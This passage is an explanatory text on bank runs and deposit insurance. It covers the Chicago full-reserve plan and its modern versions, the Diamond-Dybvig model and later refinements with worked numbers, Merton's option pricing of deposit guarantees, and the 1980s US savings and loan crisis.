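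Someone still bears the losses on loans. If borrowers default on 15, the investors in the last column lose 15, much as they would on any other company's securities. In the middle column, the shareholders lose 5 and the government loses 10. Depositors or their insurer lost the same 10 when the thin bank failed, so a version of full-reserve banking that leaves the government as the main lender to banks stops runs but doesn't protect taxpayers.

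Fisher cared at least as much about booms and slumps. When a bank lends $1,000, it credits the borrower's account with a new deposit, and when the borrower repays, the deposit disappears. The money supply therefore grows when banks lend more in good times and shrinks when they lend less in bad times, as it did between 1929 and 1933. Under full reserves, lenders could lend only money that already existed. The Roosevelt administration studied the plan, and Senator Bronson Cutting introduced a bill based on it, but Congress had already chosen insurance, which let banks operate much as before.

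### Later versions

In *The Chicago Plan Revisited* (2012), Benes and Kumhof of the International Monetary Fund tested Fisher's claims with a computer model of the US economy. The model's banks start with assets worth 200 percent of a year's national output, funded by deposits of 184 percent and equity of 16 percent. The government lends the banks new reserves worth 184 percent of output. It then cancels 120 percent of that debt in exchange for the banks' government bonds, mortgages, consumer loans and short-term business loans, and forgives the borrowers those loans. The banks keep their loans for business investment, worth 80 percent, which are funded by equity of 9 percent and government credit of 71 percent.

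In Benes and Kumhof's model, output ends up almost 10 percent higher, mainly because interest rates and taxes fall. The government goes from owing 80 percent of output to being owed slightly more than it owes. These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Benes and Kumhof count the new money as government equity because nobody can demand anything else in exchange for it, but if the government had to pay market interest on that money, it would cost about as much as ordinary debt. The banks can borrow only from the government, so the model cannot be used to study what happens if runnable debt appears elsewhere. With 9 of equity for every 80 of loans, the public would start to bear losses once the loans lost about 11 percent of their value.

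Cochrane (2014), in *Toward a Run-free Financial System*, leaves much more of the funding to private investors. Any bank or investment fund that promised a fixed value on demand would have to back the promise entirely with short-term government debt. Banks would fund their loans mostly with equity. Financial firms would pay a tax of perhaps five cents a year on each dollar of short-term debt they still issued. Cochrane gives the example of investment banks that funded each $30 of securities with $29 of overnight loans in 2008. The tax on those loans would be $1.45 a year, nearly 5 percent of the assets, which would wipe out the profit on most portfolios. A manufacturer that badly needed a small overnight loan could still borrow and pay the tax.

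Cochrane prefers the tax to a minimum capital ratio because no ratio marks the point where a bank becomes safe. A bank has no reason to exceed a legal minimum, but a tax would reward it for each additional dollar of runnable debt it gives up. The tax would also show how much that debt is worth to firms that say they cannot do without it. The rate would be mostly guesswork at first, and Cochrane admits it may be wrong.

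Mervyn King, who was governor of the Bank of England during the 2008 crisis, proposed a halfway arrangement in *The End of Alchemy* (2016). Banks would pledge loans and securities in advance to the central bank, which would decide in calm times how much it would lend against each. A bank's reserves plus this guaranteed borrowing would have to cover all its deposits and other debt due within a year. Suppose the thin bank keeps 10 in reserves and pledges its other 90, against which the central bank will lend 60 cents on the dollar. Its reserves and guaranteed borrowing total 10 + 54 = 64, so it must cut its runnable liabilities from 95 to 64 and raise 31 more in equity or long-term debt.

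In a run, the bank pays out its 10 and borrows the other 54. The central bank loses money only if the pledged loans bring in less than 60 cents on the dollar. Its staff would have read the loan files beforehand, which J. P. Morgan's examiners could not do at the Knickerbocker in 1907. If the central bank lent nothing against private loans, King's rule would become the Chicago plan, and if it lent their full value, the rule would hardly restrain banks. Banks would therefore lobby hard for generous terms.

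About three quarters of Swiss voters rejected a stricter reform in June 2018. Under the "sovereign money" initiative, only the Swiss National Bank could have created money, including the balances in ordinary payment accounts, and commercial banks would have had to keep those accounts off their own balance sheets. The government and the National Bank campaigned against it, arguing that it was a risky experiment that would make credit more expensive.

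### Would full reserves work?

Critics of full reserves say that money available on demand would no longer fund long-term loans, and that the economy would run short of safe, liquid savings. Cochrane answers that people once needed large balances because they could not sell investments quickly, and now they can. A phone could sell $2.50 of a stock fund when its owner buys a coffee. In 2014 there was already about $18 trillion of federal debt to back money for people who still want a fixed value.

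This works well for payments but less well for emergency savings. Someone who loses a job in a slump would have to sell the stock fund when its price is low. Cochrane himself thinks that even investors without debts stopped buying risky assets in 2008. Cautious households would therefore probably choose accounts backed by government debt, and their savings would no longer fund private loans.

Critics of full reserves complain that credit would become scarcer. Benes and Kumhof accept that lenders would pay more for long-term private funding than for deposits, and that loan rates would rise. To address this, they would have the government fund banks at an interest rate it chooses, which would give officials great influence over the price of credit. Cochrane points out that about 80 percent of US corporate debt already comes from outside banks. Small firms that cannot sell bonds would be affected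 most. The public already bears some of the extra cost, however, because its guarantee is part of the reason deposits are cheap. No modern economy has tried full reserves, so nobody has measured how much rates would rise.

The hardest problem is to keep runnable debt from reappearing under another name. Simons worried that the securities sold by his proposed lending companies would gradually turn into money, and by 1946 he wanted to abolish corporate debt altogether. Cochrane would apply the tax widely, since any firms left out would grow until they became dangerous. Banks might disguise borrowing as options trades, but he expects regulators to spot this more easily if banks normally have almost no short-term debt.

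The interest caps that began with the 1933 Act encouraged the growth of money market funds, which invested in short-term debt and promised savers a fixed value on demand with no equity or insurance behind it. According to the FDIC history, the best rate on an ordinary insured account in the late 1970s averaged a little more than 2 percentage points below what savers could get elsewhere, and that was enough to draw them away. A tax of five cents on the dollar would give issuers a stronger reason to avoid it, whether through foreign firms or through newer instruments such as stablecoins, digital tokens that promise to be worth a dollar.

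## Economic models of bank runs, 1980 to 2005

The Chicago plan would have ended runs by separating demand deposits from lending. To judge what the public would lose, economists had to explain why banks combine the two, which they could not do precisely until the 1980s. Irving Fisher wrote in 1911 that depositors run when a bank's risky assets no longer cover what it owes, and John Bryant took a similar view in a 1980 model. In *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, Diamond and Dybvig (1983) described a bank that can fail in a run even though its assets are perfectly safe. They shared the 2022 Nobel prize in economics with Ben Bernanke. In his prize lecture, *Multiple Equilibria*, Dybvig (2022) calls their theory a plausible mechanism for Bernanke's finding that bank failures deepened the Great Depression.

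### A bank with a hundred depositors

Diamond later worked through the model with simple numbers. A hundred people each have 1 unit of savings and can buy an asset that pays 1 if they end the investment early and 2 if they hold it to the end. Twenty-five of them will need their money early, and the other 75 can wait. Nobody knows beforehand which group they will be in. When they find out, they cannot prove it, so no ordinary insurer can cover the risk.

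People who buy the asset directly get 1 per unit invested if they need their money early and 2 if they can wait. A bank can offer payoffs in between. It takes 1 from each of 100 depositors, buys the asset, and promises each depositor 1.28 early or 1.813 late. When 25 depositors withdraw early, the bank liquidates 32 units of the asset to pay them 25 × 1.28 = 32. The other 68 units grow to 136, which gives each of the remaining 75 depositors 1.813.

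Depositors get 1.68 on average from the bank, against 1.75 from holding the asset, so people who did not mind risk would choose the asset. Depositors can still prefer the bank if an extra unit matters more to them when they have little. Diamond measures their satisfaction with an amount c as 1 − 1/c. On that scale, holding the asset scores 0.375 on average and the bank deposit 0.391.

The promises of 1.28 and 1.813 are the best the bank can make with these preferences. If R is what the asset pays late and t is the share of people who need cash early, the best early payment is

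r1 = √R ÷ (1 − t + t√R).

With R = 2 and t = 1/4, this comes to 1.28. A higher payment would reduce the patient depositors' satisfaction by more than it raised the others'.

The bank has another advantage if ending the investment early loses money. An individual will need either all of their savings early or none, but the bank knows that a quarter of its depositors will withdraw early and can keep just enough cash to pay them. Suppose the asset paid back only 0.5 when ended early. Someone investing alone who wanted to be sure of 0.9 early could get at most 1.2 late, while a bank that paid 0.9 early could pay 2.07 late.

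### Why everyone might run

The thin bank in the first section owed 95 against loans that would have fetched 90 in a hurry. Diamond's bank is in a similar position on purpose. If all its depositors ask for their money early, it owes them 128 and can raise only 100. What the patient depositors get for waiting depends on the share f of all depositors who withdraw early:

r2(f) = (1 − f × r1) × R ÷ (1 − f).

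The early withdrawals use up f × r1 of each unit of the bank's assets. The rest grows by a factor of R, and the depositors who waited share it.

| Share withdrawing early | Payment for waiting | Payment for withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.813 | 1.28 |
| 40% | 1.63 | 1.28 |
| 50% | 1.44 | 1.28 |
| 56.25% | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 65% | 0.96 | 1.28 |
| 75% | 0.32 | 1.28 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.28 for the first 78 people |

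If patient depositors expect only the 25 who need cash to withdraw, they do better by waiting, so they wait and their expectation proves right. Economists call this an equilibrium, meaning that nobody could gain by changing only their own choice. But if patient depositors expect everyone to withdraw, waiting leaves them nothing, while joining the queue gives them about a 78 percent chance of 1.28. They then run, and that expectation also proves right, even though the bank's assets are as sound as in the first case.

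Waiting and withdrawing pay the same when r2(f) equals r1. Solving for f gives (R − r1) ÷ (r1 × (R − 1)), or 0.72 ÷ 1.28, which is 56.25 percent. Since 25 people withdraw anyway, patient depositors will run if they expect more than about 31 of the 75 patient depositors to run.

A small worry does not start a run, because depositors who expect 27 percent to withdraw will still wait. Diamond argues that a run requires something that nearly everyone sees and knows others have seen, such as a newspaper story about the bank. Even readers who know the story is false may run because they expect others to believe it. He adds that a bank is wise to have a large lobby, so that a queue does not reach the street and alarm people walking past.

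In a run, depositors do worse than if the bank had never existed. They get 1 on average and risk getting nothing, whereas on their own they would be sure of at least 1. People will still put some of their savings in the bank if they think a run is unlikely enough. The bank could rule out runs by promising only 1 to those who withdraw early, but depositors would then get 1 early or 2 late, exactly what the asset pays without a bank. Diamond and Dybvig conclude that a demand deposit immune to runs "provides no liquidity services". Their bank has no shareholders, however, and equity can change that conclusion.

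### Suspension and deposit insurance

The bank can also stop runs by announcing that it will suspend withdrawals after paying 25 people. Patient depositors then know that 68 units of the asset will remain whatever the others do, so they will get 1.813 for waiting. They have no reason to run, and the bank never has to suspend withdrawals. Any cutoff between 25 and 56.25 percent of depositors would work.

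This remedy depends on the bank knowing how many people really need cash. Suppose the number is between 20 and 35. A bank that stops paying after 25 people may turn away up to ten who need their money. One that waits until 35 avoids this, but it still cannot pay everyone the right amount, because it must pay the first people in the queue before it knows how long the queue is. The best early payment is about 1.31 when 20 people need cash and 1.24 when 35 do. Diamond and Dybvig prove that no contract can fully solve this problem if a bank must serve depositors in the order they arrive.

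A government can do better in the model because it can tax people after they have withdrawn. If all 100 depositors withdrew, the bank would owe 28 more than it had, and the government could take back 0.28 from each of them, leaving each with 1. Diamond and Dybvig set the tax so that withdrawers are left with 1 whenever more people withdraw than could possibly need to. The government returns any money the bank does not need for withdrawals, so the bank can keep more of the asset and pay 2 to those who waited, and no one gains by running. When the bank knows how many people need cash, the guarantee prevents the run and the government never collects the tax, so any damage the tax would have done does not matter. When the number varies, the government has to use the tax in ordinary times to adjust the early payments.

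A private insurer would have to hold money in reserve to make its promise believable, and it could not invest that money in the long-term asset. A central bank could achieve the same result by buying the bank's assets for more than they would fetch if liquidated early. But it can also refuse to lend, as the Federal Reserve often did in the 1930s, and depositors who expect a refusal may run. Insurance written into law does not depend on a decision made during the crisis.

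### Tradable shares

Charles Jacklin showed in 1987 that people could get the same payments without a bank vulnerable to runs. A company sells 100 shares for 1 each and buys the asset. It pays an early dividend of 0.32 per share, which leaves 68 units of the asset to grow to 136, or 1.36 per share. The 25 people who need cash sell their shares to the other 75, who spend their total dividends of 24 on them. The price is therefore 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, and each seller ends up with 0.32 + 0.96 = 1.28. Each buyer ends up with one and a third shares, worth 1.813. Shareholders cannot demand repayment from the company, so they cannot run on it.

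Trading also makes it hard for Diamond's bank to attract depositors. Someone who buys the asset directly while everyone else uses the bank gets 2 if they can wait, instead of the bank's 1.813. If they need cash early, they can sell the asset to a patient depositor, who withdraws money from the bank to buy it. The depositor gains at any price up to about 1.41, so the seller can get more than the bank's 1.28. Everyone would therefore prefer to buy the asset directly, and the bank would have no depositors left.

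The share scheme fully matches deposits only because each person in the model cares about money at just one of the two dates. Jacklin found that with less extreme preferences, deposits could do better than shares, but only if depositors could not trade in this way. The model therefore explains why banks exist only if something stops people from trading the assets themselves. Loans to small businesses are a plausible example of assets that are hard to trade, because few outsiders know what they are worth.

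### Runs as discipline

Charles Calomiris and Charles Kahn argued in 1991 that the threat of a run keeps bankers honest. Depositors who withdraw first are repaid in full, so some of them have a reason to watch the banker. If they see the banker about to do something that would lose their money, they withdraw it, which stops the banker and warns other depositors. Uninsured depositors in the farm states did favor banks with more equity, but the slow decline of most failing banks before 1934 suggests that this discipline often came late.

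*Liquidity Risk, Liquidity Creation, and Financial Fragility* (Diamond and Rajan, 2001) presents a different theory, in which depositors do not need to investigate anything. Suppose a business borrows 1 for a project that will earn 1.5. The original lender knows the business well and could seize its assets and put them to another use worth 1.1. The owner can threaten to walk away unless the lender accepts 1.1, so the lender can collect only that much. A stranger who bought the loan could collect only 0.8. A lender who suddenly needs cash would therefore get far less by selling the loan than by keeping it. In one of Diamond and Rajan's examples, a lender with more than a 42 percent chance of needing cash early will not make the loan, even though the project is profitable.

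The lender would like to borrow 1.1 against the loan, but must promise to keep collecting from the business. If the money came from a single investor, the lender could later say, "Accept 0.8, or I will stop collecting." The investor would accept, since they could do no better alone. But if the lender sets up a bank and borrows from many depositors, the threat fails. The loan is worth 0.8 in the depositors' hands, enough to repay about 73 of every 100 in full. Each depositor does better by withdrawing than by accepting a cut, because those who accept may be left with nothing. They all run, the loan passes to them or to a buyer, and the banker gets nothing. The banker therefore never makes the threat, and depositors can safely lend the full 1.1.

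Diamond and Rajan use this theory to argue that the Chicago plan, by replacing runnable debt, would reduce lending to businesses that are hard for outsiders to understand. They make a similar argument against letting banks suspend withdrawals at will and against insuring every deposit, since insured depositors would not run on a banker who tried to renegotiate. They accept that regulators could supply some of the missing discipline by punishing the managers of weak banks or closing the banks quickly.

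In the basic version of their model, the business faces no unexpected events, so the threat of a run does no harm. In practice a recession can make loans lose value, and depositors would then run on honest bankers too. Diamond and Rajan add this risk in *A Theory of Bank Capital* and find a reason for banks to hold equity. More equity makes a bank more likely to survive but reduces how much it can raise against its loans, so the best amount depends on how risky the loans are. They do not show that actual banks have chosen that amount, and banks with guaranteed debts have a reason to choose less.

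### Runs on banks with weak prospects

Diamond and Dybvig do not say how likely each equilibrium is. Goldstein and Pauzner point out in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (2005) that without these probabilities, nobody can tell whether banks do more good than harm. In their model, the asset is risky and may pay nothing at the end, but it is more likely to succeed when the economy is strong. Each depositor has a slightly different private estimate of how strong the economy is.

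Depositors whose estimates are bad enough will withdraw whatever the others do. Someone with a slightly better estimate might prefer to wait, but knows that some of the others probably have estimates bad enough to make them withdraw, and so withdraws too. The same reasoning then applies to someone with a slightly better estimate still. Similar reasoning works down from conditions so good that nobody would run. Goldstein and Pauzner prove that the two chains of reasoning meet at a single threshold. Patient depositors run if their estimate is below it and wait if it is above.

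When the private estimates are very accurate, a depositor exactly at the threshold thinks every withdrawal share from 25 to 100 percent equally likely. At that point withdrawing and waiting must be equally attractive, which makes it possible to calculate the threshold. As an illustration, suppose the asset pays 2 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, a quarter of depositors need cash, and depositors care only about their average payment. Goldstein and Pauzner's condition then gives these figures:

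| Promised early payment | Chance of success below which patient depositors would withdraw even if the others waited | Chance of success below which there is a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.05 | 53% | 66% |
| 1.10 | 57% | 80% |
| 1.15 | 61% | 95% |

A bank that promises 1.10 and has a 70 percent chance of success will suffer a run, even though its patient depositors would all have waited if they had trusted one another to wait. The run is still a panic, but the bank's weak prospects trigger it. If the bank promises 1, there are no panics, and depositors withdraw only when ending the investment early is the better choice. Each increase in the promised payment makes panics possible at stronger banks. These panics would still mainly hit weak banks, which fits the finding of Correia and colleagues that failures with runs could be predicted from banks' accounts.

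Goldstein and Pauzner find that banks should still promise more than 1, as long as conditions that justify ending the investment early are rare enough. The best promise is lower than in Diamond and Dybvig's model because the bank must weigh the benefit to people who need cash against the cost of more runs. If the government insured banks, they might promise too much, because each would bear only part of the cost of a run.

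The single threshold depends on depositors having slightly different information. If an announcement gave them all the same information, both of Diamond and Dybvig's equilibria could return. In a 1988 model by V. V. Chari and Ravi Jagannathan, runs can spread by imitation. Uninformed depositors see a queue and take it as a sign that others know something bad about the bank, when the people in it may just need cash.

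### Does the model describe real banks?

George Selgin, an economist who favors lightly regulated banking, thinks Diamond and Dybvig based their model on a legend about American banks. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he notes that the number of countries with national deposit insurance rose from 20 to 87 in the two decades after 1983, and suspects that their 1983 paper helped cause this. He acknowledges that financial crises abroad must have contributed too.

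Selgin objects that, historically, runs usually followed real losses. The 1983 paper mentions recent runs on Hartford Federal Savings and Loan and Abilene National Bank, but Hartford Federal had just lost a record $7.3 million in a year and Abilene had suffered large loan losses. Selgin also cites Barry Wigmore's finding that many people withdrew money in early 1933 because they expected Roosevelt to devalue the dollar. They wanted gold and could reasonably have thought their banks were sound. Marginal Revolution's *My criticism of the Diamond-Dybvig model* (2022) claims more broadly that virtually all known runs came from insolvency.

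That claim is too strong, since some of the runs that Correia and colleagues found began with false rumors. But few of those runs ended in failure, so the objection holds for most bank failures. Sound banks often borrowed from other banks or suspended withdrawals, but the simplest version of the model leaves out both responses.

Another objection is that a theory with two possible outcomes fits any history. For example, Canada had no banking panic in the 1930s, and under Diamond and Dybvig's model one could attribute that to luck. Goldstein and Pauzner largely answer this objection, since their model predicts which conditions lead to runs and how those conditions change when banks promise depositors more.

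In a second essay for the Cato Institute, Selgin criticizes the case for government insurance. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, the bank has to pay depositors in the order they arrive, but the government can wait to see how many withdraw before setting the tax. The economist Neil Wallace argued that this treats the two unequally. Hu McCulloch and Min-Teh Yu added that if the bank could also wait, it could write the same adjustment into its contracts and would not need the government. Real governments do have an advantage because they can borrow during a crisis and collect taxes over many years, but the model leaves this out, so it is not part of what Diamond and Dybvig proved.

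Selgin also points out that nobody in the model uses deposits to pay for things. The bank holds all the goods, so when it suspends withdrawals, people who need goods go without. He built a version in which merchants accept deposits as payment, and suspension does no harm. The suspension of 1907 fell between the two versions, because people could still pay by check but employers were short of banknotes for wages.

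Economists have also tried to design private contracts that would prevent runs. Green and Lin (1996), in *Implementing Efficient Allocations in a Model of Financial Intermediation*, found that with a limited number of depositors and a flexible enough contract, a bank could give everyone the best possible payments without giving anyone a reason to run. Peck and Shell (2003), in *Equilibrium Bank Runs*, also allowed a wide range of contracts, including partial suspension, but constructed examples in which a run could still happen under the best one. Whether such contracts can prevent runs therefore depends on the details of the model. Goldstein and Pauzner observed that banks do not offer them, possibly because a bank that could pay less when withdrawals were heavy might lie about how heavy they were.

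Defenders of the model value it mainly for explaining why banks take on debt that exposes them to runs. Chicago Booth Review (2015) notes that earlier economists had explained why runs were destructive, but had no model of why banks exist despite them. The reasoning also applies to any firm that funds long-term assets with short-term debt. Diamond and Dybvig said so in 1983, and Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, used the same argument in August 2009 to explain the panic of the previous autumn. The model convincingly shows that sound assets do not protect such a firm from a run. It does not establish that most runs happen this way, or that only a government can stop them.

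### Capital and risky assets

Selgin cites Kevin Dowd, who showed that patient depositors in Diamond's bank have no reason to run if shareholders supply at least r1 − 1 for each unit of deposits. If the bank promises 1.28 for early withdrawal, this is 0.28 per unit, or 28 in total. The bank then has assets of 128, enough to pay every depositor 1.28 at once. Equity of about 22 percent of assets therefore rules out runs without suspension or insurance, and depositors get the same service as before. Dowd notes that a smaller amount might be enough, and that shareholders would have to find the investment worthwhile. Without equity, the bank was immune to runs only when it was useless, so Diamond and Dybvig's conclusion depends heavily on leaving out shareholders.

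They also assume that the asset always pays 2, so deposit insurance cannot encourage the bank to gamble. Suppose instead that the bank has owners who keep whatever is left after paying depositors, and that after the early withdrawals it can move its remaining 68 units into an investment that pays 3 half the time and nothing otherwise. The safe asset brings in 136, all of which goes to depositors. If the gamble succeeds, it brings in 204 and the owners keep 68. If it fails, the insurer pays the depositors their 136. The gamble lowers the average return from 136 to 102, but the owners gain and insured depositors have no reason to object.

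In their conclusion, Diamond and Dybvig expected that some form of government insurance would still be worth having if banks could choose their risks, but that it would have to come with regulation, much as lenders restrict what a company may do with their money. Denise Hazlett later studied a version of their model with risky assets, in which insurance prevented runs but encouraged too much risk. Rules that limited the risk also made the insurance less effective against runs. The later *Optimal Bank Regulation in the Presence of Credit and Run Risk* extends Goldstein and Pauzner's method so that the chance of a run depends on the bank's balance sheet and profits as well as on what it promises depositors.

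## The savings and loan crisis and the incentives created by deposit insurance, 1980 to 1995

Robert Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, worked out what deposit insurance costs when a bank's assets are risky. He showed that the insurance gives the bank's shareholders a put option, the right to sell something at an agreed price however little it has become worth. If the bank's assets end up worth more than its deposits, the shareholders keep the bank. If the assets are worth less, the shareholders walk away, and the insurer in effect buys the assets for the full amount of the deposits.

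Suppose the thin bank, with 100 of assets and 95 of deposits, buys assets that are equally likely to be worth 110 or 90. Its shareholders will have either 15 or nothing, so their stake of 5 is now worth 7.5 on average. The insurer loses 5 half the time, or 2.5 on average, which is exactly what the shareholders gain. If the thick bank, with 80 of deposits, made the same gamble, its shareholders would have either 30 or 10, which averages to the 20 they started with.

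### What a guarantee costs

Real assets can change in value by any amount, so Merton used the formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published in 1973 for pricing options on shares. The cost of the guarantee per dollar of deposits is

N(h2) − N(h1) ÷ d,

where h1 = (ln d − v/2) ÷ √v and h2 = h1 + √v.

Here d is deposits divided by assets, and v is the variance of the assets' value over the period. N(x) is the probability that a variable following the standard bell curve falls below x. The square root of v is the assets' volatility. If volatility is 5 percent for a year, the assets will end the year within about 5 percent of their expected value two times out of three. Leaving aside any extra return that risky assets earn on average, N(h2) is the chance that the bank will be insolvent at the end of the period and the insurer will have to pay. The second term is what the insurer expects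 to recover from the assets.

For the thin bank at 5 percent volatility, d is 0.95 and v is 0.0025. The insurer expects to pay out 0.15845 per dollar of deposits and recover 0.15438, so the guarantee costs 0.00407 per dollar, or 0.39 on deposits of 95. The same calculation at other volatilities gives these yearly costs:

| Asset volatility | Thin bank (deposits 95) | Thick bank (deposits 80) |
|---|---|---|
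| 5% | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 1.89 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 5.52 | 1.19 |

Congress set the premium in 1935 at one twelfth of 1 percent of deposits, so the thin bank would pay only 0.08 a year, however it invested the money. Raising its volatility from 5 to 10 percent would increase the value of its guarantee by 1.50, or 30 percent of its shareholders' stake. The same change would give the thick bank's shareholders only 0.04 on a stake of 20, so they would have little reason to make it. The bond bank's guarantee costs the insurer the same as the thick bank's, because both banks have 80 of deposits and the bond bank's bondholders lose money before the insurer does.

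A flat deposit insurance premium subsidizes risk, and more capital shrinks the subsidy. McCulloch (1978), in *Interest Rate Risk and Capital Adequacy for Traditional Banks and Financial Intermediaries*, described two remedies that economists had proposed. The insurer could let banks choose their own capital and risk and charge each one a fair premium, or it could keep one premium and require each bank to hold enough capital to make that premium fair. McCulloch saw no essential difference between them, since both rely on the same relationship between risk, capital and premium.

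### How often the insurer looks

Merton's model covers the period until the insurer next audits the bank and can close it. Maude and Perraudin (1995) point out in *Pricing Deposit Insurance in the United Kingdom* that if audits cost nothing, regulators could watch a bank's assets continuously and close it the moment its equity ran out, so the guarantee would be worth nothing. Constant monitoring is expensive, however, and Merton added its cost to the model in a second paper in 1978.

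More frequent audits can greatly reduce the cost of the guarantee. Suppose examiners audit the thin bank every three months instead of once a year, and each time make shareholders restore any lost capital or give up the bank. At a yearly volatility of 5 percent, the guarantee then costs about 0.07 a year instead of 0.39.

McCulloch warned that even constant examination would leave some risk. The Black-Scholes formula assumes that prices move smoothly and that very large changes are extremely rare, but bond prices sometimes jump. A jump can wipe out a bank's capital before anyone can act, so the formula understates the cost of insuring the bank. McCulloch also observed that interest-rate losses do not average out across banks as losses from embezzlement do. In most years they would cause no failures, but once every ten or a hundred years all the banks would be in trouble at once.

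Merton's model can also overstate the rewards of gambling because it leaves out the limit on what a bank can earn from loans. Ritchken, Thomson and Popova (1995), in *The Changing Role of Banks and the Changing Value of Deposit Guarantees*, note that a lender can never receive more than the interest and principal it is owed. Riskier loans expose a bank to bigger losses, but its gains are still capped, unlike the gains from owning property or shares.

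Nobody can observe the market value of a bank's assets or their volatility, so economists usually infer both from the bank's share price. Laeven (2002), in *Bank Risk and Deposit Insurance*, did this to estimate the cost of insuring deposits at 144 listed banks in 14 economies from 1991 to 1998. The estimated cost was higher in countries that suffered banking crises, and it helped somewhat to predict which banks would get into distress. Banks with a few large owners took the most risk. Laeven also cites a study of 15 Thai banks, which found that costs before the 1997 crisis were highest at the banks that the government later took over or closed, or that foreigners bought.

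### Old mortgages and new interest rates

In 1980 the United States had about 4,000 federally insured savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, with assets of $604 billion, mostly in home mortgages. The thrifts had their own insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC). It belonged to the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which also chartered and regulated thrifts and had long promoted the industry's growth to encourage home ownership.

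Thrifts had lent for decades at fixed interest rates, using savings that people could withdraw at any time. When market rates rose sharply at the end of the 1970s, thrifts had to pay savers more while still earning the old rates on their existing mortgages. The FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* gives the example of a $100,000 mortgage at 8 percent, which a buyer in the early 1980s might have valued at only $80,000. The thrift still owed its savers the full $100,000, so it could be $20,000 short on a loan whose borrower had never missed a payment.

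The savings and loan industry lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. Its tangible capital fell from 5.3 percent of assets in 1980 to 0.5 percent in 1982, and even that figure left out most of the fall in the market value of its mortgages. From 1980 to 1982, 118 thrifts with assets of $43 billion failed, compared with 143 thrifts with assets of $4.5 billion in the previous 45 years. At the end of 1982, another 415 thrifts with assets of $220 billion were insolvent but still open.

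### Keeping insolvent thrifts open

A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost FSLIC about $25 billion, but FSLIC had $6.3 billion. The Reagan administration strongly opposed spending public money on the problem and did not want to alarm the public by closing hundreds of thrifts. Many officials also believed that the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. An insolvent thrift could keep paying its bills for a long time because homeowners made monthly mortgage payments while most savers left their interest in their accounts.

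The Bank Board therefore changed the rules so that fewer thrifts would count as insolvent. It cut the capital requirement from 5 percent of insured deposits to 4 percent in November 1980 and 3 percent in January 1982. New thrifts had 20 years to reach that level, and the calculation used average deposits over the past five years, so a thrift that grew quickly needed very little capital. According to the FDIC, the owners of a new thrift could put in $2 million and have $1.3 billion of assets by the end of the first year, or about 15 cents of capital for every $100 of assets.

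The accounting rules also changed. A thrift that sold a mortgage at a loss because rates had risen could spread the loss over ten years and count the unrecognized part as an asset. The most important change concerned mergers. If a healthy thrift took over the one whose $100,000 mortgage was now worth $80,000, it recorded the missing $20,000 as an asset called goodwill. From July 1982 it could write off the goodwill over as much as 40 years, at $500 a year, while recording the mortgage's return to $100,000 as income over about ten years, at $2,000 a year. The merger therefore added about $1,500 a year to reported profits for the first decade, although the buyer had taken on a thrift that could not repay its depositors. By the end of 1983 goodwill made up 67 percent of the industry's capital under the Bank Board's rules.

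An insolvent thrift that remains open has a strong reason to take risks. Suppose it has assets of 95 and deposits of 100. If the authorities closed it today, its owners would get nothing. If it stays open for a year, Merton's method gives their shares a value of 0.39 if the assets have a volatility of 5 percent, 1.89 at 10 percent and 5.52 at 20 percent. The owners therefore do best by taking more risk, which economists call gambling for resurrection. If the gamble works, the thrift recovers, but if it fails, the insurer bears a larger loss.

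### Deregulation and growth

In 1980 and 1982 Congress passed two laws meant to help troubled thrifts recover by earning more. The first began to remove the caps on deposit interest and raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000. It also let federally chartered thrifts lend to developers to buy land and build on it. The second, the Garn–St Germain Act, abolished the limit on how much these thrifts could lend against a property, so a developer could borrow the full appraised value of a project without putting in any money. Several states gave the thrifts they chartered even more freedom. From January 1983, California let its state-chartered thrifts invest without limit in real estate.

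The Bank Board had also relaxed its ownership rules. Before April 1982, a federally chartered thrift with shareholders needed at least 400 of them, and no one could own more than 10 percent. The Board dropped these rules and let buyers pay with land or other property instead of cash. These changes made it easier for people to buy thrifts and profit from taking risks with them. In 1980 savers collectively owned four fifths of the insured thrifts, which had no shareholders. By 1986 thrifts with shareholders controlled 64 percent of the industry's assets.

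From the end of 1982 to the end of 1985, thrifts' assets grew by 56 percent, more than twice the rate at banks. Any thrift that offered a slightly higher interest rate could attract money from all over the country. A saver with $1 million could spread it across ten thrifts and have all of it insured, and brokers arranged such transfers. Because their deposits were insured, savers had no reason to ask why a thrift was paying a higher rate.

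The insurance limit explains only part of the growth. In June 1984, thrifts growing by more than 50 percent a year got 28 percent of their funding from large deposits and from short-term loans secured on their assets. Some of these lenders had collateral, and others may have expected the government to protect them even above the limit. By bidding for funds, insolvent thrifts also raised the rates that sound banks and thrifts had to pay.

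Mortgages fell from 78 percent of thrifts' assets in 1981 to 56 percent in 1986. Thrifts bought casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, but according to the FDIC's history, loans to property developers probably did most of the damage. Some of the new owners committed fraud. Many others had no banking experience or, like the property developers who bought thrifts, had serious conflicts of interest.

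Supervision was weakest in the years when thrifts grew fastest. The average Bank Board examiner earned $24,775 in 1984, compared with $37,900 at the Federal Reserve, and thrifts often hired away experienced examiners. Until 1987, examiners had no authority to make thrifts set money aside promptly for bad loans. The Board moved its southwestern office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983, and the number of examinations there fell by a third just as lending in Texas began to grow rapidly.

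Interest rates fell sharply in 1983, which made many traditional thrifts profitable again, as officials had hoped. But insolvent thrifts still held 35 percent of the industry's assets, and regulators were letting them grow along with the rest. When the Bank Board began to limit growth and risky investments in late 1984, the industry, the administration and important members of Congress fought it. The Board also could not act until a thrift was insolvent under the Board's own lenient accounting rules.

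### Closure and the bill

Property prices in the Southwest then collapsed, and in 1986 Congress withdrew tax breaks it had granted to commercial property in 1981. By the end of that year FSLIC was insolvent, and its debts exceeded its assets by $6.3 billion. Nearly half of the industry's assets were in thrifts with tangible capital of 2 percent or less. Congress set up a company in 1987 to borrow money for FSLIC, but the company had raised only $8.2 billion by 1989.

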